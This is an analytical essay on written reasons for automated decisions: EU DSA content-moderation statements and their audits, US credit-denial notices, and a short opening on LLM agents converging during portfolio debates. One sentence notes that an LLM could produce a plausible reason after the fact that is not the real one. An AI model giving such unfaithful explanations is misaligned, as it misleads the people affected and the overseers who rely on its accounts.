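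Agents also influence one another. In one of Huang and colleagues' debates, four agents initially proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the fifth round, all four proposed between 55% and 61%. Most of the convergence happened in their first revision.

Huang and colleagues then tried to preserve some disagreement. When the portfolios converged too quickly, the agents had to revise again and could change their proposals by at most 10%. In debates between two agents, this raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (p = 0.028). With a third agent, the improvement was only 0.04 and could easily have been chance. They also tried several other interventions, so the 0.14 gain may have been partly luck.

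An agent's final rationale may give a sensible argument for holding cash without mentioning that the agent proposed holding much less before it read the others' proposals. If the operator also published the first proposals, readers could see how much each agent's proposal changed and whether four matching rationales began as four separate opinions.

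## Reasons the law requires: content moderation and credit

When an online platform removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account, European Union law requires it to give the user a written reason and send a copy to a public database. Over six months in 2026, 367 platforms sent 3.8 billion copies, according to the European Commission, which runs the database. That is about 245 a second. The platforms declared 43% of the decisions fully automated.

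American lenders have had a similar duty to the people they refuse since the 1970s, but their reasons stay private.

### What a platform has to report

The European duty comes from Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list what each "statement of reasons" must contain at a minimum:

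- the restriction, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the content or the platform found it
- whether the platform used automated means to find the content or to decide about it
- the law or contract term that the content broke, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can contest the decision

The wording must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law gives no benchmark for this, so in practice each platform decides how specific to be.

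The database turns these duties into a form, which has had 35 fields since July 2025. In an earlier version with 33 fields, Kaushal and colleagues counted 23 with a fixed list of choices and 10 that took free text. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the fields below contain most of the reasoning.

| Field | Form | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground (illegal, or against the platform's terms) | Choice of two | Yes |
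| Category, such as scams or self-harm | Fixed list | Yes |
| Finer keywords, such as phishing | Fixed list | No |
| Facts and circumstances | Up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Law or term relied on | Up to 500 characters | Yes |
| Why the content breaks it | Up to 2,000 characters | Yes |

Platforms declare automation in two more fields. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated. Neither field identifies the software or what triggered it, so the free text is the only place to state what drove the decision.

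### Missing detail

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from 19 to 28 November 2023, covering shops and app stores as well as social media. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of them, put the same paragraph in the facts field 99.5% of the time, saying that it takes "various information into consideration", such as product data and website quality. TikTok used one sentence about its own investigations in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram each used one sentence for content and another for accounts, stating only that the terms of use had been violated.

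A sentence that a platform repeats in every decision has no incremental information, because anyone who knows which platform made the decision can write it in advance. The sentence may still be true, so a test for false statements would not detect this problem.

The other fields are sometimes more informative than the facts field. Google Shopping's most common entry for the term relied on was "Promotional overlay on image" (37% of cases), from which a merchant can work out what to fix. Facebook always entered section 3.2 of its terms of service. An audit of the facts field alone would therefore underrate Google's explanations but rate Facebook's about correctly.

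AliExpress, a Chinese-owned marketplace, showed that a platform can give specific reasons for a large number of decisions. It gave detailed explanations for 173,292 items it had marked as illegal, and told some sellers which brand name they had entered wrongly. Most of the explanations were in Chinese, though, which makes them less useful to European readers.

Social media platforms also left optional fields empty. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023. None recorded the language of the content. Only half used keywords, and all of YouTube's keywords were "other". Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, covered four months and 439 million statements, and found that platforms applied 99.13% of restrictions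 across the EU or the wider European Economic Area, although what counts as illegal differs from country to country. That fits Kaushal and colleagues' finding that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms and only 0.2% cited the law.

These early audits largely agree, but they aren't independent. The ten days in November fall within the 100 days, which fall within the four months. All three could have covered a period when platforms were still setting up their systems.

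Later data makes that excuse less convincing. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.58 billion statements by the same eight platforms from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. On average, platforms put 42.68% of their statements in the vague category "scope of platform service" during the first 100 days, and 41.04% a year later.

Tessa and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether platforms moderated differently around the vote. They saw no clear change in the number or speed of decisions, even though platforms had described special election measures in their risk reports. The platforms may still have acted, because a measure that prevents people from posting something produces no statement, and a vague category could hide a real change.

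Two spikes in September 2024 show how much outsiders depend on the label to interpret the data. On 11 September LinkedIn suddenly restricted many comments and filed them under negative effects on civic discourse or elections. The comments dated from mid-July, between the parliamentary vote and the election of the Commission's president, so the researchers could connect the spike to the elections with some confidence. Facebook's statements during its spike on 29 September cited section 3.2, as they did on every other day, so nobody outside the company can tell what happened.

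*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) looked more closely at far fewer statements, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading the number was 24. Brandes had expected most to explain it. The exact numbers mean little, because a language model did the grading, only Brandes checked it, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. But the form has a field for this explanation, and platforms had to fill it in.

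The one statement that passed under both readings concerned a browser extension, which the platform removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. Another platform told a host that updating some registration information would allow short-term stays again. This explanation comes close to naming a decision driver, because the host learns what change would reverse the decision.

The form may encourage vagueness. Anything that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also breaks the terms, so a platform that removes a nude photo can truthfully pick either a narrow category or the catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions." The catch-all has its own keywords for nudity and adult sexual material, and it topped the Commission's list of reported violations in 2026.

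Ranucci and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. They had an LLM sort the written policies of 31 services into the database's 17 categories, and it chose the catch-all for 21.4% of its assignments, more than any other. The LLM had no reason to be evasive. It wasn't very accurate either: in a check of 75 passages, the one human reader agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories it assigned. The overlap in the official keywords is better evidence, since anyone can see it in the published form. (The paper also treats the 99.8% figure as a measure of catch-all reporting. It measures only the choice between law and terms, and a platform can cite its terms and still name a narrow category.)

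### False detail

An empty or generic field is easy to find from the record alone, but a false entry can look better than a true one. Brandes demonstrated this with an invented record of a labelling decision from which one person had dissented. After Brandes rewrote the dissent as agreement, the record still passed four automated checks and read as a good explanation, and only another record of the same event could have exposed the change.

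Some false entries are easy to spot. On 10 May 2024 TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements, about 0.1% of its total that day, that dated its moderation of content before the content's publication. In Brandes's sample, one platform admitted that it had copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content to get the form accepted. Another entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

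To find less obvious errors, researchers compare the database with the transparency reports that platforms publish separately. X declared no automation in its first 100 days of statements, but in its own report for an overlapping period it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. X also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which would be very unusual if people did all the work by hand.

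X's entries are hard to defend, but a mismatch between a platform's report and its database entries isn't always dishonest. Meta reported that software had automatically removed 94% of the content taken down on Facebook, yet it classed none of those decisions as fully automated in the database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci suggest that Meta chose "partially" because people check the system's accuracy, although no person takes part in the individual decision. TikTok classed 95% of its removals as automated in the database but only 45% in its report. The report covered only September 2023, and the database opened on the 25th of that month, so the two periods barely overlap and some of the difference could be a real change. The Commission's 43% combines entries based on each platform's own definition of automation, so it is a rough guide at best.

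In July 2025 the Commission introduced a standard format for transparency reports, partly to make such comparisons easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) used the new format to check 630 million statements from the second half of that year. The table shows how many times platforms acted on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

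| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two columns should match, and different labels explain part of the gap between them. Snapchat filed about 1.8 million statements as responses to users' notices of illegal content, but its report lists fewer than 3,000 such actions, so it probably filed many of its own decisions under the wrong heading. Even counting all of these statements in the table would bring Snapchat's database total to only about 2.4 million, so most of the actions in its report seem to have no public statement.

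If platforms leave out millions of decisions, and the missing ones differ from the rest, any study of the database's text would give a distorted picture of moderation, even if it analyzed the published reasons perfectly.

### Do scale and privacy excuse the vagueness?

People can't write 245 thoughtful explanations a second, so software has to write them. These explanations can still be specific. For example, a program that rejects a picture because it detected text across the image can state that reason. Giving a specific reason is harder when a model scores a post 0.93 for harassment without identifying any phrase. An LLM could write a plausible reason afterwards, but experiments on models' explanations suggest that it may not be the real one, so it may be more honest for the platform to use a template.

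Privacy is a better excuse for vague statements in the database. Platforms must remove personal data before submitting a statement, and the most specific reason is often personal, such as "you accused your neighbour of theft in your second paragraph". The user may therefore receive a fuller explanation than the database shows. The public copy also omits the instructions for contesting the decision because they concern only the recipient, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. None of the audits described here examined the statements users received, so they can't show how well platforms explain their decisions to them.

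But privacy can't explain all the missing detail. Facebook could say which part of section 3.2 an account had violated without identifying anyone.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the applicant the lender's specific reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons given must be the principal ones, and stating that the applicant failed to reach the lender's minimum score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

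Many lenders choose from a standard list of reasons, often stored as numbered codes. The regulation includes a sample form with entries such as "length of employment". In a 2022 circular on AI, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a second circular on AI, in 2023, it added that ticking the nearest box on the sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, which may have included these two, but the duty to give specific, principal reasons doesn't depend on the circulars.

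This standard is stricter than the DSA's, because the lender must give the factors that counted most against the applicant. But a principal reason did not necessarily drive the decision. The commentary allows several ways to select reasons from a scoring system, and one is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant has 160.

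| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Income | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 160 | 220 | 290 |

The main reason on the notice will be the short credit history, which scores 30 points below average. But even the longest possible history would add only 35 points, bringing the applicant to 195, and the lender would still refuse the loan. The same goes for the share of credit in use, and a longer time in the job would add even less. Income doesn't appear on the notice because the applicant's is average, but a high enough income would add 45 points, and the lender would approve the loan.

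The notice accurately identifies where the applicant was weak and follows an accepted method, but it doesn't show what would have changed the decision. A lender with a more complex model might instead use Shapley values, which also divide up responsibility for a score without identifying the change that would reverse the result.

A lender could easily measure how often this happens. It could take 1,000 refused applications, set the factor listed first on each notice to its best realistic value, and rerun the model. It could then repeat the test with a factor the notice left out. If the unlisted factors reversed as many refusals as the listed ones, the notices would be a poor guide to what drove the decisions.

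### A reason without the case

Outsiders can't run this test on lenders because they have neither the applications nor the model. They can't run it on content moderation either. The database gives them billions of stated reasons but not the posts or the model, and the statements can't be traced to particular content or users.

A researcher who can't see the post can't tell whether the written reason adds anything to it. Suppose a platform removes a comment and gives harassment as the reason. The database entry looks the same whether the comment contains an obvious threat or seems harmless. If it contains a threat, the reason adds almost nothing for someone who has read the comment. If it seems harmless, the reason may show how the platform interprets its rule, or it may be a mistake.

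Papaevangelou and Votta cite a proposal to link each decision to its content through a web address or other identifier. This would help with posts that a platform has only demoted or labelled, but a link to a removed post would not work unless the platform kept a copy for researchers. The Commission directs researchers who need the content to Article 40 of the DSA, which allows approved researchers to request data from the largest platforms. However, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci describe widespread difficulties in getting access.

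Researchers couldn't test faithfulness even if they had the content. They could delete the insult from a removed comment, but only the platform can run the edited version through the same system, with the same account history and settings.

The people affected can sometimes roughly test a stated reason themselves. A merchant whose product Google Shopping disabled for a promotional overlay can remove the overlay and upload the picture again. If the product stays up, the stated reason was probably right, though the second upload might have faced a different check. A merchant who learns only that Google considered "various information" doesn't know what to change. Refused borrowers have more trouble testing a reason, because it can take months to pay down a debt and apply again, and by then their income or the lender's pass mark may have changed too.

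A consumer group could collect these attempts and compare a few hundred merchants who changed only what the platform had objected to with others who resubmitted their listings unchanged. This would provide a rough counterfactual test without access to the platform's software.
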